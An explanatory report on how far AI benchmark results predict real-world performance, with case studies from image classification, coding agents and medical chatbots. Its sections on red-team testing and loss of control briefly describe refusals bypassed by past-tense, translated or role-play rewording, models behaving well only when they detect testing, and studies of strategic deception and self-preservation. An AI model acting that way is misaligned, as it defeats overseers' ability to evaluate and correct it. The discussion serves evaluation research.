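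The office can at least work out how much a gap in the test matters. Suppose one claimant in ten leaves out a fact on which the answer depends. The test had no such questions, so the assistant's accuracy on them could be anything from 0 to 100%. If it gets 92% of the other questions right, its overall accuracy is between 83% and 93%. That range includes the 90% limit, and testing another thousand complete questions from caseworkers would not narrow it. Mukundan and colleagues argue that when evidence supports only a range, an institution should ask whether its decision would be justified throughout that range. By that standard the office should not buy the assistant yet, although a small test on incomplete questions might be enough to decide.

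Accuracy can also change within one kind of question. Caseworkers and claimants may both ask complex questions, but the claimants' questions are likely to be vaguer. If the assistant answered only 66% of the claimants' complex questions correctly, its overall accuracy would be 88.5% even if the mix of questions were the same as in the test.

An average over a broad kind of question may also hide a group of people whom the system serves badly. If one group asks 5% of all questions and the system answers only half of those correctly, the average is still 92% when accuracy for everyone else is 94.2%. *Benchmarked Yet Not Measured* (Mondal and Bhardwaj, 2026) calls this "distributional concealment" and identifies it as one of three recurring failures in 28 documented deployments. In one case, a tenant-screening score obscured racial disparities and disparities affecting people with housing vouchers.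 The deployments are not a random sample, so they show how averages can mislead but not how often they do.

Finally, people may change what they ask once the assistant exists. Claimants who used to read a leaflet might type in routine questions, which would lower the share of complex ones. If the answers seem good, people might start describing their whole situation, which would raise it. Past enquiries give a reasonable first estimate of the shares, but the office should count again after launch.

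### A general theory of carrying results over

Pearl and Bareinboim (2014), in *External Validity*, developed a mathematical theory of when researchers may apply the result of an experiment to a new population. They call such a result *transportable*. In their main example, researchers run a trial in Los Angeles, measure a treatment's effect in each age group, and want to know its effect in New York, where people are older on average. If the effect at each age is the same in both cities, they can use this formula:

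P\*(y | do(x)) = Σ P(y | do(x), z) P\*(z), summed over the age groups z

The left side is the probability of outcome y in New York if everyone there received treatment x. The asterisks mark quantities for New York, and "do(x)" means that researchers assign the treatment instead of observing who chose it. The office's formula has the same form, with a right answer as the outcome, kinds of question in place of age groups, and the shares wₖ in place of New York's mix of ages.

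Pearl and Bareinboim then show how easily this reasoning can go wrong. Suppose nobody recorded age, and the researchers know only that people's language skills differ between the two cities. These skills tend to vary with age but have no effect on the outcome. If New Yorkers are the same age as Angelenos but learn the skills earlier, the Los Angeles result applies unchanged, and reweighting by skill would introduce an error. If the skills differ because the ages differ, the researchers need to reweight. The recorded data can fit both explanations equally well, so the researchers need information about the cities that is not in the data.

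The office's label "complex" may be a similar stand-in. Staff apply it when two or more rules interact, but the assistant might instead have trouble with long pages of guidance, which the complex questions in the test happen to involve. If claimants' complex questions concern different benefits with shorter pages, the 76% would not apply to them.

In another example, the treatment changes the variable used for reweighting, such as a patient's cholesterol level. Shares from before the treatment are then the wrong ones to use, just as past enquiries may be a poor guide to what claimants will ask an assistant.

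Pearl and Bareinboim draw *selection diagrams* to keep track of such assumptions. Arrows run from causes to effects, and a square marks each place where the two settings might work differently. A variable without a square is assumed to have the same mechanism in both. A result is transportable if the diagram, the experiment and observations from both settings are together enough to determine the answer for the new setting. If every variable has a square, the experiment doesn't help. *A General Algorithm for Deciding Transportability of Experimental Results* (2013) gives a procedure that finds a formula for calculating the answer whenever one exists.

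The office does not need the full mathematics, but it can ask where the squares would go:

| What may differ between test and use | What the office can do |
|---|---|
| Share of complex questions | Reweight with the real shares |
| Wording and completeness of questions | Test some of claimants' own questions, then reweight |
| Which questions people bring to an assistant | Count the shares again after launch |
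| The assistant itself, after an update | Run a new test |

The office cannot use the theory to find out which of these differences exist, but applying it makes people state what they are assuming. Pearl and Bareinboim observe that researchers prefer to "declare threats in public and make assumptions in private", usually listing possible threats to external validity without saying what would have to be true for a result to carry over.

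### The re-creation of ImageNet

*Do ImageNet Classifiers Generalize to ImageNet?* (Recht, Roelofs and colleagues, 2019) shows how much image classifiers' scores can fall on a new test, even when researchers try to keep everything the same. The researchers repeated the process used to build the original ImageNet test set, taking photographs from the same website, Flickr, and from a similar period. Online workers then followed nearly the same instructions to pick out the photographs that showed a given object. The new test had 10,000 images, ten for each class of object.

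Every model did worse on the new images, by 11 to 14 points for most of them. The best fell from 83% to 72%, a loss equal to about five years of progress in the field. The order of the models hardly changed, and the new scores followed a straight line:

new accuracy = 1.11 × original accuracy − 20.2 points

For a model that scored 78.3% on the original test, for example, the line predicts 66.7%, and the model actually scored 67.0%.

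Chance could not explain the drop, because the margin of error with 10,000 images is about one point. Each point of improvement on the old test came with 1.1 points on the new one, which is evidence against another possible cause, that researchers had spent years adjusting their models to the original test. If that had caused the drop, recent models should have gained less on the new images than on the old ones.

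Recht and colleagues concluded that the new images were probably slightly harder. They measured how often workers picked each image as an example of its class, then built three test sets from the same pool of photographs:

| Rule for choosing images | Average share of workers who picked an image | Change in accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Match the original test's shares | 73% | −11.8 points |
| At least 70% of workers picked it | 85% | −3.2 points |
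| The most-picked images in each class | 93% | +2.1 points |

All three sets contained correctly labelled photographs, but accuracy varied by 14 points depending on the rule used to select them. That difference was as large as the spread in accuracy among nearly all the modern models in the study.

The set in the top row matched the original most closely but produced the largest drop, which is puzzling if difficulty was the cause. Engstrom, Ilyas and colleagues (2020), in *Identifying Statistical Bias in Dataset Replication*, found that the matching was flawed. A limited number of workers had judged each image, so some images looked easier to recognise than they were. After they took new measurements and corrected for this bias, only about 3.6 (±1.5) of the 11.7 points remained unexplained.

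The two studies are good evidence that reweighting can work well, but only with a carefully measured variable that affects accuracy. Both tests had equal numbers of images from each class, so reweighting by class would have predicted no drop in accuracy. Most of the drop disappeared once researchers properly accounted for how recognisable the images were.

Recht and colleagues also offer a simple model of why the ranking stayed the same. If each image is equally difficult for all models, harder images lower every score without changing the ranking. The statistical model from NIST AI 800-3 adds a term for each system's particular strengths and weaknesses, which can change the ranking.

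A buyer who only has to choose the better of two products can rely on a ranking, even if both would score lower in use. But the benefits office has a fixed threshold of 90%, so a general drop of a few points could change its decision.

### When rankings do not carry over

*Accuracy on the Line* (2021) reports the same pattern in many other image datasets, with a precise linear trend between accuracy on familiar and unfamiliar data across a wide range of models. But on photographs from wildlife cameras, models that had first trained on ImageNet followed a different line from models that had trained only on the wildlife photographs. Two models with the same test score could therefore have different accuracy in a new setting, depending on their training.

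Teney, Oh and colleagues (2022), in *ID and OOD Performance Are Sometimes Inversely Correlated on Real-world Datasets*, showed that models that do better on data like their training data (in-distribution, or ID) can do worse on data unlike it (out-of-distribution, or OOD). They took networks trained on Camelyon17, a set of medical images, and retrained the last layer for one to ten passes through the data. Within nearly every group of models, those that did better on familiar images did worse on unfamiliar ones. They found the same pattern, to varying degrees, on four of five other datasets.

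A higher test score can accompany worse performance in deployment when a clue is helpful in the test but misleading in deployment. If most photographs of cows in a test show grass, a model that relies on grass to recognize cows will score well but do badly on cows at the beach. The more it relies on grass, the larger both effects will be.

Teney and colleagues think earlier studies missed the reversal because they compared too narrow a range of models. When they plotted only the models trained for ten passes over the data, their own results showed no reversal either. Where the reversal does occur, a developer who always keeps the version with the best test score may discard the one that would work best in use.

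Gevers and Daelemans (2026), in *Benchmarking the Benchmarks*, tested 23 language models on four popular common-sense benchmarks. They compared the results with performance on eight other tasks that need the same kind of unstated knowledge, such as understanding indirect requests. They checked whether the benchmark scores improved predictions of how a model family left out of the calculation would do on those tasks, beyond predictions based on model size and scores on unrelated tests. The scores helped consistently for only a few tasks, mainly one on people's false beliefs and one on whether a story is physically possible. Corrected versions of the benchmarks predicted no better than the originals, so removing faulty questions does not by itself make a test more useful for predicting other results.

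Some of these weak results may be due to chance. The tasks that the benchmarks predicted worst included one with only 31 items, where a model's score could easily be 8 points too high or low. The models were also fairly small or old by current standards, and the eight tasks are themselves tests rather than actual use.

The top of a ranking may be more stable than the rest. *Automated Logging Is Language-Sensitive* (2026) compared seven language models at adding logging statements to software in six programming-language ecosystems. The same two models led in every language, but scores varied, as did the order of the other models. A buyer choosing the overall leader could have used results from any of the languages, but would have needed a test in the relevant language to compare two cheaper models.

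If a benchmark ranks systems badly for a particular purpose, changing the weight of each question may help. *Aligning Language Model Benchmarks with Pairwise Preferences* (2026) chooses weights that reproduce an outside ranking, such as one based on human judgements. In experiments with 4,576 models and six benchmarks, weights chosen using small and medium-sized models also improved the rankings of much larger ones. Unlike weights based on shares of use, these weights come from preferences about models, so they are only as good as those preferences. The method improves the order of models but does not predict how accurate any of them will be.

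### When the evidence settles the decision

Mansouri and Arai (2026), in *Deployment-complete benchmarking*, call a benchmark complete for a given decision if the same action is right for all systems with the same evidence. The evidence is incomplete if two systems could have identical results but only one is fit for use.

The office's card is incomplete in this sense. Two assistants could give identical answers to the 400 test questions, with 288 routine and 76 complex questions correct. But when the guidance does not cover a question, one refers the claimant to a caseworker and the other invents an answer. The office should reject the second assistant, but nothing on the card distinguishes it from the first. Further analysis of the 400 answers would not help, so the office needs a new measurement, such as the planned test with 200 questions that the guidance does not cover.

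Mansouri and Arai demonstrate the problem on artificial data with known mathematical properties, which they call controlled response spaces. They built prediction intervals that should contain the true value 95% of the time. The intervals did so 94.98% of the time for the responses that the benchmark measured, but only 10.07% of the time for a different response that mattered in deployment and that the benchmark had not measured. Widening the intervals to allow for the unmeasured part raised coverage to 94.91%. In a related experiment, they assumed that the benchmark had no measurement error. Even then, with the largest unmeasured part they tried, the evidence settled the decision for only 45.4% of candidates.

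These figures show that a method can be reliable for what a benchmark measures and almost useless for something else. They don't measure how often this happens with real systems, because the researchers chose how far the deployment response would differ from the measured ones.

They also tried the idea on real data from toxicology and materials science, though not on language models. In the toxicology data, they used the results of seven laboratory tests on a compound to predict the result of an eighth. Predicting the most common result among similar compounds led to a wrong decision for 1.19% of compounds. A more cautious rule made an immediate decision only if at least 50 earlier compounds had the same seven results and all agreed on the eighth. It sent every other compound for the eighth test, and wrong decisions fell to 0.027%.

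The cautious rule settled only 0.66% of compounds immediately, so almost all the improvement came from running the missing test on nearly everything. The researchers calculated that this would be worthwhile only if the test cost less than about 1.2% as much as a wrong decision. In the materials data, where 20.3% of predictions were wrong, the extra test would be worthwhile at up to 20.7% of the cost of a wrong decision.

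Strict completeness is too demanding for most purchases, because one can nearly always imagine a system with the same results that ought to be rejected. Mansouri and Arai therefore also give a version that allows for a small expected loss. It is still useful for a buyer to ask, before a test, whether a product could get a given result and yet be a mistake to buy.

### Claims about safety

The same problems arise when a developer reports that a model gave no harmful answers in a *red-team* test, in which people or software try to provoke harmful behaviour. Kaur lists three conditions that such a test must meet before it supports a claim about deployment:

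- Statistical sufficiency: the test is large enough to detect the differences in safety that matter.
- Distributional validity: the test inputs represent the inputs that the model will receive in use.
- Structural generalization: the model avoids the harm itself and has not merely learned to refuse particular wordings.

The rarer a harm is, the more prompts a test needs to detect it. AdvBench, a widely used set of harmful requests, has 520 prompts. If none of them produces a harmful answer, the true rate could still be as high as 0.57%, or about one in 174, at 95% confidence. A model that gave one harmful answer per thousand prompts would have a 59% chance of giving none on the test. Reducing that chance below 5% would take nearly 3,000 prompts. For a harm rate of one in a hundred, 299 prompts would be enough, so Kaur rejects the view that such benchmarks are close to worthless.

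Related prompts weaken this evidence, just as related questions widen the interval around an accuracy score. If 520 prompts come in groups of ten, with a modest correlation within each group, they provide about as much evidence as 274 independent prompts.

To check whether benchmark prompts resemble real use, Kaur compared the benchmarks AdvBench and HarmBench with 9,089 requests from ordinary chatbot users. The benchmark prompts were over three times as similar to one another as to the users' requests. This result is limited as evidence against the benchmarks because they are meant to imitate attackers, not ordinary users. Kaur acknowledges this and knows of no large public collection of real attacks to use instead.

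Structural generalization fails when a model refuses a request in its usual form but complies when someone puts it in the past tense, translates it or presents it as role-play. It also fails when a model behaves well only because it recognises that it is being tested. Testers can check for the first kind of failure by including several versions of each request and reporting how much the results differ.

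Evaluators can get stronger evidence without adding prompts by using attackers who succeed much more often against unsafe models than safe ones. Suppose a team of expert attackers succeeds against 90% of unsafe models but only 10% of acceptably safe ones. If the team fails against a new model, that result is nine times as likely from a safe model as from an unsafe one. Kaur calculates that an ordinary benchmark would need roughly 4,400 prompts to provide the same evidence about a harm rate of one in a thousand. If the team succeeded against 85% of the safe models too, its failure would be only 1.5 times as likely from a safe model. Developers who cite a failed attack as evidence of safety should therefore report how often the same attackers succeeded against models known to be unsafe. The 90% and 10% are illustrative, and the real rates would be difficult to measure.

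### The evidence on loss of control

The European Union's Code of Practice lists loss of control among the systemic risks that developers must assess. *Assessing the Empirical Evidence for Loss of Control from Agentic General-Purpose AI* (Uuk, Koivula and colleagues, 2026) uses the term for a situation where developers can no longer reliably predict or steer an AI system's behaviour. The paper reviews 19 studies of eight properties that could contribute to loss of control, including strategic deception, self-preservation and a model's ability to copy itself without help.

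Some studies covered several properties, so there were 25 combinations of study and property to assess. Three of the authors independently rated each one for construct validity, external validity and how fully the study covered the property, and settled disagreements by majority vote. The questions on external validity included whether the test conditions were realistic and whether the model might have detected that it was being tested. None of the 25 received the top rating, "reasonable", for external validity. Twenty-four received "proceed with caution" and one received "insufficient".

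Uuk and colleagues conclude that the evidence makes loss of control "weakly plausible". They are judging the quality and direction of the evidence, not estimating that the risk is small. They chose influential studies, which probably favours striking demonstrations of dangerous behaviour, and still found no strong evidence that any of the eight properties is present.

The ratings are best treated as informed opinion. Of the 25 combinations, 24 got the same grade, so the scale does little to separate better studies from worse ones. The raters also saw lists of possible problems that language models had drafted, so their judgements were not fully independent. Their conclusions depend partly on how strict they were. A more generous rater could have reached the opposite verdict on situational awareness, which is a model's knowledge of itself and its circumstances. The review covers systems from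 mid-2025 or earlier, so it provides little evidence about the abilities of current ones.

When a test has poor external validity, it is unclear whether it exaggerates or understates the danger. In one study of self-preservation, the scenarios made a harmful action the only way for models to protect their goals, which may have prompted behaviour that would be rare in practice. The researchers thought the artificial setting might instead have hidden some of the problem.

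More realistic tests would help settle such questions, but for the most dangerous abilities they may be impossible to run responsibly. For example, researchers can test whether a model can carry out separate steps of copying itself to other computers, but they can't release it on the open internet to find out whether it would succeed.

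## Coding benchmarks compared with real software work

Software development has some of the best evidence on how test scores relate to actual use. Public projects keep their old bug reports, the changes that fixed the bugs, and reviewers' comments on those changes. Researchers can turn these records into tests and ask the same reviewers to assess an AI system's answers.

### How SWE-bench scores a change

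SWE-bench, a coding benchmark from 2023, takes its tasks from 12 open-source Python projects. The model receives a description of a real bug or request, along with the project's code from before the fix, and writes a change. Software then runs two sets of tests that the model has not seen. The first set fails on the old code and should pass once the problem is fixed. The second set passed before the change and should still pass, which checks for damage to other parts of the code. The change counts as correct only if it passes every test.

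OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) describes how the company made a cleaner version of SWE-bench in 2024. Three engineers reviewed each of 1,699 items, and the company kept 500 as SWE-bench Verified.

The maintainers who decide whether to accept ("merge") a change into a project look for more than this. *Introducing FrontierCode* (Lu, Pan and colleagues, 2026) also requires a change to follow the project's conventions, touch only what it needs to, and come with tests that would catch the original bug. In one of its examples, a project needed a new function that would print all its warnings. Claude Opus 4.8 used the function for the first line of a long warning but sent the remaining lines directly to the error output. Users would see the same text, but if a developer later changed where the function sends warnings, the long ones would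 be split between two places.

### What maintainers thought of changes that passed

METR (2026) asked four maintainers from three of the SWE-bench projects to review 296 AI-written changes, 265 of which had passed the benchmark's tests. The changes came from five models released between mid-2024 and September 2025: Claude 3.5 Sonnet, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, Claude Opus 4, GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5. The maintainers also reviewed 47 human-written changes that the projects had accepted, and they were not told which changes were AI-written.

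The maintainers would have accepted only 68% of the human changes. Since all of these had already been merged, METR treated 68% as the highest score to expect and divided each model's acceptance rate by it. After this adjustment, the models' average score was about 24 percentage points lower when judged by the maintainers than by the automatic tests. The maintainers would have rejected roughly half of the AI changes that passed the tests.

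Without the adjustment, the gap was 35 points. The five models passed the tests on about 56% of the issues, which implies that maintainers accepted changes for about 21%, or a little under four in ten of the AI changes that had passed. They accepted nearly seven in ten of the human ones.

The human figure of 68% is uncertain because it is based on only 47 changes. Its 95% interval runs from about 54% to 80%, and METR's intervals do not include this uncertainty. At those extremes, the adjusted share of passing AI changes that maintainers would accept is about 70% or 47%. "Half" is therefore approximate, though the gap between passing and being accepted is still clear at either end.

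Maintainers rejected changes mainly for not properly fixing the problem, breaking other code, or having poor code quality. The mix of reasons changed as models improved. Claude 3.7 Sonnet passed many more tests than Claude 3.5 Sonnet, but more of its passing changes failed to fix the problem. Many of Claude Opus 4's failures were only about code quality, and Claude Sonnet 4.5 mainly improved on that. GPT-5's code quality was substantially worse than that of the Claude models.

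The models were at some disadvantage because each had one attempt and no feedback, while a human developer normally gets comments and tries again. METR therefore does not claim that the models were incapable of writing acceptable changes, and it thinks better prompts could fix many of the quality problems. However, the maintainers made acceptance easier by ignoring the usual requirement that a change include its own tests.

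In an earlier study with worse results, METR staff reviewed Claude 3.7 Sonnet's work on 18 tasks from large projects. The model passed the projects' tests on 38% of them, but none of its changes was ready to merge. These tasks were much bigger, with human solutions averaging over 500 changed lines, compared with about 17 in the later study.

The benefits office could use METR's design to check qualities its marking rule leaves out, such as tone. Staff could mix 50 of the assistant's answers that were marked right with 50 written by caseworkers, and ask a senior colleague which ones the office should send. If the colleague approved 90% of the caseworkers' answers and 70% of the assistant's, dividing 70 by 90 would give an adjusted figure of 78%.

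### Why OpenAI dropped SWE-bench Verified

Maintainers rejected many changes that had passed the tests. OpenAI also found tests that failed good changes. It audited 138 problems that its o3 model had not consistently solved in 64 attempts, with at least six engineers reviewing each one. In 59.4% of them, the tests or the description had faults serious enough to make the problem extremely hard or impossible.

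The most common fault was a test that required one particular way of writing the solution. In one case, the tests called a function named "get_annotation", which the problem description never mentioned, so a working solution that used any other name would fail. Other tests checked for features that were not in the description.

The faulty problems made up about 16% of the whole benchmark, so a model that solved everything else would score about 84%. The best published score was already 80.9%, up from 74.9% six months earlier. Contamination made the remaining gains harder to interpret. Every model OpenAI checked could reproduce parts of some original fixes or problem descriptions, and GPT-5.2 solved 31 problems OpenAI considered almost impossible. In February 2026, OpenAI stopped reporting scores on the benchmark and advised other developers to do the same.

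Epoch AI's *SWE-bench Verified* now labels the benchmark "Flawed", though the research group had earlier estimated that only 5% to 10% of the items were faulty. METR's maintainers found a wrongly rejected change for only one of 27 issues, but this doesn't necessarily conflict with OpenAI's audit. METR's sample was small, and OpenAI deliberately looked at problems that a strong model kept failing, where bad tests are most likely to be found.

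OpenAI recommended SWE-bench Pro instead, which has longer and more realistic tasks. The best score on its 731 public tasks rose from 23.3% to 80.3% within eight months. OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* then estimated that about 30% of these tasks were broken and withdrew the recommendation. If that estimate is right, at least 10 points of the 80.3% came from broken tasks. Some of the broken tasks had tests so weak that an incomplete fix could pass.

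### FrontierCode 2.0

FrontierCode is designed to include the maintainer's judgement in the score. Cognition, which sells the coding agent Devin, published the current version on 27 October 2026. *FrontierCode 2.0* (2026) says that more than 20 open-source developers wrote the tasks, using projects they maintain and spending over 40 hours on each. The instructions are deliberately incomplete. For example, if a prompt mentions a bug in one place and related code has the same bug, the agent is expected to fix both.

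The developers also wrote the marking criteria for each task. Software checks some of these, such as whether the agent's own tests correctly fail on the old code. A language model judges others, such as readability. Some criteria are "blockers", meaning that a maintainer would refuse a change that failed them. A change that fails any blocker scores zero, and any other change scores the weighted share of criteria it meets. A score of 45% therefore does not mean that maintainers would merge 45% of the changes. If an agent met 80% of the criteria on one task and failed a blocker on another, it would pass half the tasks but score 40% overall.

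| Model | FrontierCode 1.1 | FrontierCode 2.0 | Fall in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 54.6% | 45.5% | 9.1 |
| GPT-6 Astra | 53.3% | 42.8% | 10.5 |
| SWE-2 (Cognition) | 50.0% | 23.9% | 26.1 |
| Grok 4.7 | 47.6% | 28.6% | 19.0 |
| Gemini 4 Argon | 47.5% | 26.3% | 21.2 |
| Kimi K3 | 44.2% | 17.7% | 26.5 |

In November, Anthropic's announcement of Claude Fable 5.2 gave that model a score of 49.1%, the highest in the company's comparison.

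Cognition has a commercial interest in the results, because it also trains SWE-2. In *Introducing SWE-2* (2026), it used the previous version of the benchmark to argue that its model was close to the best available. On the new version, SWE-2 fell from third to sixth of the eight models listed, which suggests that Cognition did not design the test to favor its own product. SWE-2 is a further-trained version of Kimi K3, and it led Kimi K3 by 5.8 points on the old version and 6.2 on the new one. The benefit of the extra training therefore seems to have carried over to the new tasks, which is some evidence against Cognition having tuned SWE-2 to the old ones.

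Outsiders have little information for checking the benchmark. Cognition keeps the tasks private to avoid contamination, and Epoch AI's *FrontierCode 1.1* marks the previous version "Not enough info". The benchmark may also set a higher standard than ordinary projects do. In 80% of the tasks, the reference solution differs from the change the project accepted, often because the benchmark's reviewers had found subtle faults in the original. Some changes that projects merged would probably fail the benchmark. METR's maintainers approved only 68% of such changes, so 100% is the wrong standard for an AI system on this benchmark too.

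### Time saved is a different outcome

A company usually buys a coding assistant to save its developers time, and neither tests nor maintainers' verdicts measure that. Suppose a task takes a developer 60 minutes by hand. An agent completes it correctly with probability p, and the developer spends r minutes instructing the agent and checking its work. If the agent fails, the developer does the task by hand, so:

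expected time = r + (1 − p) × 60 minutes

With a success rate of 50%, the expected time is 50 minutes if r is 20, which saves time, but 65 minutes if r is 35, which wastes it.

In early 2025, METR ran a randomized trial to measure how AI affected the time 16 experienced open-source developers spent on real tasks. The developers listed 246 tasks in projects they knew well, and METR randomly allowed or barred AI for each one. When AI was allowed, most used the code editor Cursor with Claude 3.5 or 3.7 Sonnet. Tasks took 19% longer with AI (95% confidence interval 2% to 39%). The developers had expected AI to cut their time by 24%, and afterwards they still believed it had cut it by 20%.

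The best models of the time could solve 40% to 52% of the issues in SWE-bench Verified on their own. METR now thinks its maintainer study makes the slowdown slightly less surprising, since many changes that pass the tests still need work. The trial's tools are so old that it is mainly of historical interest as a measure of AI's usefulness, but it is still good evidence that developers can be badly wrong about whether a tool is saving them time.

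METR began a second trial in August 2025 and reported on it in February 2026. Developers from the first trial now took an estimated 18% less time with AI, with an interval from 38% less to 9% more. Newly recruited developers took an estimated 4% less, with an interval from 15% less to 9% more. Both intervals include zero, so AI may have made no difference to how long either group took.

These estimates are probably too low because of who took part and what they worked on. More developers refused to join because they would have had to do half of their tasks without AI. Between 30% and 50% of those who joined said they had held back some tasks they did not want to do without AI. METR had also cut pay from $150 an hour to $50, which may have contributed.

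Suppose a developer has ten one-hour tasks, and AI halves the time for four of them and makes no difference to the other six. AI saves 20% of the time overall, but if the developer submits only those six tasks, even a perfectly run trial will show no saving. Random assignment cannot correct for this because the developer left out the other four tasks before assignment. METR concluded that AI was probably speeding developers up more in early 2026 than a year earlier, but that its data were weak evidence of how much. It decided to redesign the experiment.

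It is also harder to tell how long each task took now that people supervise several agents together. The Rundown AI's *OpenAI says agents finish nearly half of tasks* (2026) reports that more than two-thirds of OpenAI's researchers averaged daily peaks of at least four agents running at once.

### OpenAI's records of its own agents

OpenAI has published figures on how often agents succeed at work that its researchers actually give them. EconoTimes' *OpenAI Finds Coding Agents’ Estimated Success Rates Vary by Task* (2026) reports the results that the company released in November:

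| Work given to agents | Period | Completed without human help |
|---|---|---|
| Tasks that would take a person 2–4 hours | March | 23% |
| The same | October | 46% |
| Tasks that would take a person 4–8 hours | March | 13% |
| The same | October | 35% |
| Monitoring training runs for problems | 1 August to 18 October | 79% |
| Writing code that runs and serves models | 1 August to 18 October | 25% |

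OpenAI's September report, *Research acceleration* (2026), describes an AI classifier that examined the work, estimated how long a person would have needed, and looked for evidence of how the task had turned out. No maintainer or fixed set of tests decided what counted as a success. OpenAI left out tasks whose outcome remained uncertain, which can skew the success rate. If 40 of 100 tasks succeed, 40 fail and 20 are uncertain, the reported rate is 50%, but the true rate could be anywhere from 40% to 60%. OpenAI updated its method for the November figures, so they should not be compared with those from September.

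The growth since March is also hard to interpret. OpenAI warns that researchers may have changed which tasks they gave to agents. If they learned to keep unsuitable ones for themselves, the success rate would have risen even with the same models.

The 46% is, however, a strict measure of usefulness. A researcher who corrects an agent once and gets four hours' work has gained a great deal, but the task does not count as unaided. In the September report, more than half of the successful four-to-eight-hour tasks over the previous six months involved at least one intervention. Interviewed researchers still criticized the agents' judgement and complained of "AI slop", according to The Rundown AI.

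### Where the gap comes from

The best-measured part of the gap between benchmark scores and real software work comes from the scoring rule. METR's maintainer study scored the same model-written changes in two ways, with tests and by maintainers' judgment. The two scores differed by 24 points, and because the changes were the same, neither the choice of tasks nor the age of the models can explain the difference. It might have been smaller if the models had received feedback, but the study did not test this.

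The choice of tasks can matter even more. OpenAI's agents were three times as successful at monitoring training runs as at writing serving code. It can also reverse the ranking of two models. On Terminal-Bench 2.1, which tests work through a computer's command line, Cognition reports 92.8% for SWE-2 and 89.9% for GPT-6 Astra. On the harder Terminal-Bench 4, SWE-2 scored 27.3% and GPT-6 Astra 57.9%, so a buyer with difficult work who relied on the older test would have chosen the weaker model for that work.

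*The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) compares the length of task at which agents succeed 80% of the time on benchmarks and in everyday research. The estimates based on benchmarks were 33 times as long as the figure from OpenAI's internal work and 41 times as long as Google's. Real tasks are messier, so it is plausible that benchmarks overstate the length of task agents can handle, but the ratios are rough. The benchmark figures were converted from another index, and the companies did not use the same tasks or the same definition of success as the benchmarks.

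A study's age matters mainly when someone applies its results to a newer product. The newest model in the maintainer study is more than a year old, and nobody has repeated the study with current models. METR found weak evidence that maintainers' approval was rising about 10 points a year more slowly than test scores. Among models that were the best available when released, the difference was only 4 points a year and could easily have been due to chance.

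The effect of the human workflow is the least certain. The first developer trial shows that a capable model can slow people down, but no study described here tested the same model on the same tasks under different workflows. A team choosing between full delegation and close supervision would have to compare them on its own tasks.

Benchmark gains carried over to real work in several cases. As test scores rose, maintainers accepted more of the models' changes, and their objections shifted from broken functions towards style. The earlier of the two developer trials found a slowdown, while the later one suggests a probable speed-up. OpenAI's unaided success rate on two-to-four-hour tasks doubled in seven months, although easier assignments may explain part of the increase. The Rundown AI reports that Anthropic estimates Claude led 26% of the company's AI research and development work in August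 2026, up from under 1% in February. "Led" means that Claude did most of a task from a broad prompt under human supervision, and some of the ratings came from Claude itself.

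## Medical benchmarks compared with use by patients and doctors

Patients who use AI for medical advice have to describe the problem, understand the reply and decide what to do, a step largely absent from coding benchmarks. A mistake at any of these points can keep a correct diagnosis from helping them. Researchers at the University of Oxford measured how much benefit is lost this way in a randomized study of the general public, first posted in 2025 and published in *Nature Medicine* in February 2026.

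### The Oxford study

In *New study warns of risks in AI chatbots giving medical advice*, Bean, Rocher and colleagues (2026) report recruiting 1,298 people online to match the make-up of the UK adult population. Each person read one of ten scenarios that doctors had written, such as a young man with a severe headache after a night out, or a new mother who is constantly breathless and exhausted. Participants had to name the conditions that might be responsible and choose what to do, from looking after themselves at home to calling an ambulance.

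The researchers divided participants at random into four groups. Three groups each used one language model (GPT-4o, Llama 3 or Command R+). The control group could use anything else, and most of them used a search engine. The researchers also gave the scenarios straight to the models, with no participant in between. heise's *ChatGPT as a doctor replacement* gives the results:

| | Named a relevant condition | Chose the right level of care |
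|---|---|---|
| Models alone | 94.9% | 56.3% |
| Participants using a model | 34.5% at most | About 43% |
| Control group | 47% | About 43% |

People who used a model were worse than the control group at naming a condition and no better at choosing care. Based on a test of the models alone, we would have expected model users to do better at both.

Adam Mahdi, the senior author, told Science News (*Real-world medical questions stump AI chatbots*) that the models had the medical knowledge and the problem was their interaction with people. His explanation fits the models' results for identifying conditions better than their results for choosing a level of care. Even when given the full scenario, the models chose the wrong level of care more than four times in ten, and for a patient with a dangerous headache that choice matters more than the name of the condition.

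Ute Schmid of the University of Bamberg told heise that the comparison with the models alone is "somewhat misleading", because people with expertise had probably written those queries. Her objection makes the 60-point gap a weaker measure of what ordinary users lose, but it does not affect the comparison with the control group, in which the same kind of people worked on the same scenarios.

The participants were also only playing patients. Someone who is actually ill knows more about their symptoms than a written scenario contains and has more reason to read the reply carefully, but may also be frightened or in pain. It is hard to say whether real patients would do better or worse.

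### Where the conversations failed

In the chat logs, the models named at least one relevant condition in 65% to 73% of conversations, compared with 94.9% when given the whole scenario. Participants then named one in no more than 34.5% of cases. So about half or more of the drop from the models' 94.9% to the participants' result came after a model had mentioned a relevant condition.

The rest of the loss came earlier, when people described the problem. According to Nature Asia (2026), the researchers read 30 of the conversations closely and found that participants often gave incomplete or incorrect information, and that the models sometimes replied with misleading or wrong information. Mahdi says people tend to reveal the facts gradually.

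Small differences in wording could also change the advice. Two participants had the same scenario, a bleed on the brain, and both told GPT-4o about a headache, a stiff neck and sensitivity to light. One wrote that they had "suddenly developed the worst headache ever", and GPT-4o correctly told them to get immediate help. The other called it a "terrible headache", and GPT-4o suggested that it was a migraine and advised rest in a dark room, which could be fatal for a patient with this condition.

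Users had to separate the good advice from the bad in a model's replies. A test of the model alone counts a reply as a success if it lists the right condition among several others, but a user with little medical knowledge still has the difficult task of working out which one is right.

*Reasoning in Real World Clinical Care* (2026), a paper on autonomous clinical AI, explains the drop this way: "The knowledge had not changed; the input had." That explains the failures where patients left out facts, but not those where they read the correct condition and then dropped it, which the paper also mentions. A model that asks more questions could recover missing facts, but only clearer advice would help a user choose between five possible conditions.

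### Exam questions and simulated patients as predictors

Studies with 1,298 people are slow and expensive, so a test that predicted their results for less money would be useful. The Oxford researchers tried two kinds of cheaper test.

MedQA is a standard set of questions from medical exams. In 26 of 30 comparisons, a model's MedQA score was higher than the score of participants who used that model. The gap varied too much for a buyer to correct for it reliably by subtracting a fixed amount. Exam scores above 80% sometimes went with participant results below 20%.

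The other was simulated patients, where a second language model plays the person asking for help. Testers can run thousands of these conversations overnight, but the simulations also failed to predict the difficulties that people had. One likely reason is that a model playing a patient describes the scenario fluently and has no trouble with a long reply. Simulated patients are still useful for finding faults during development, but this result is a good reason not to use them as the last test before release.

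### Newer models

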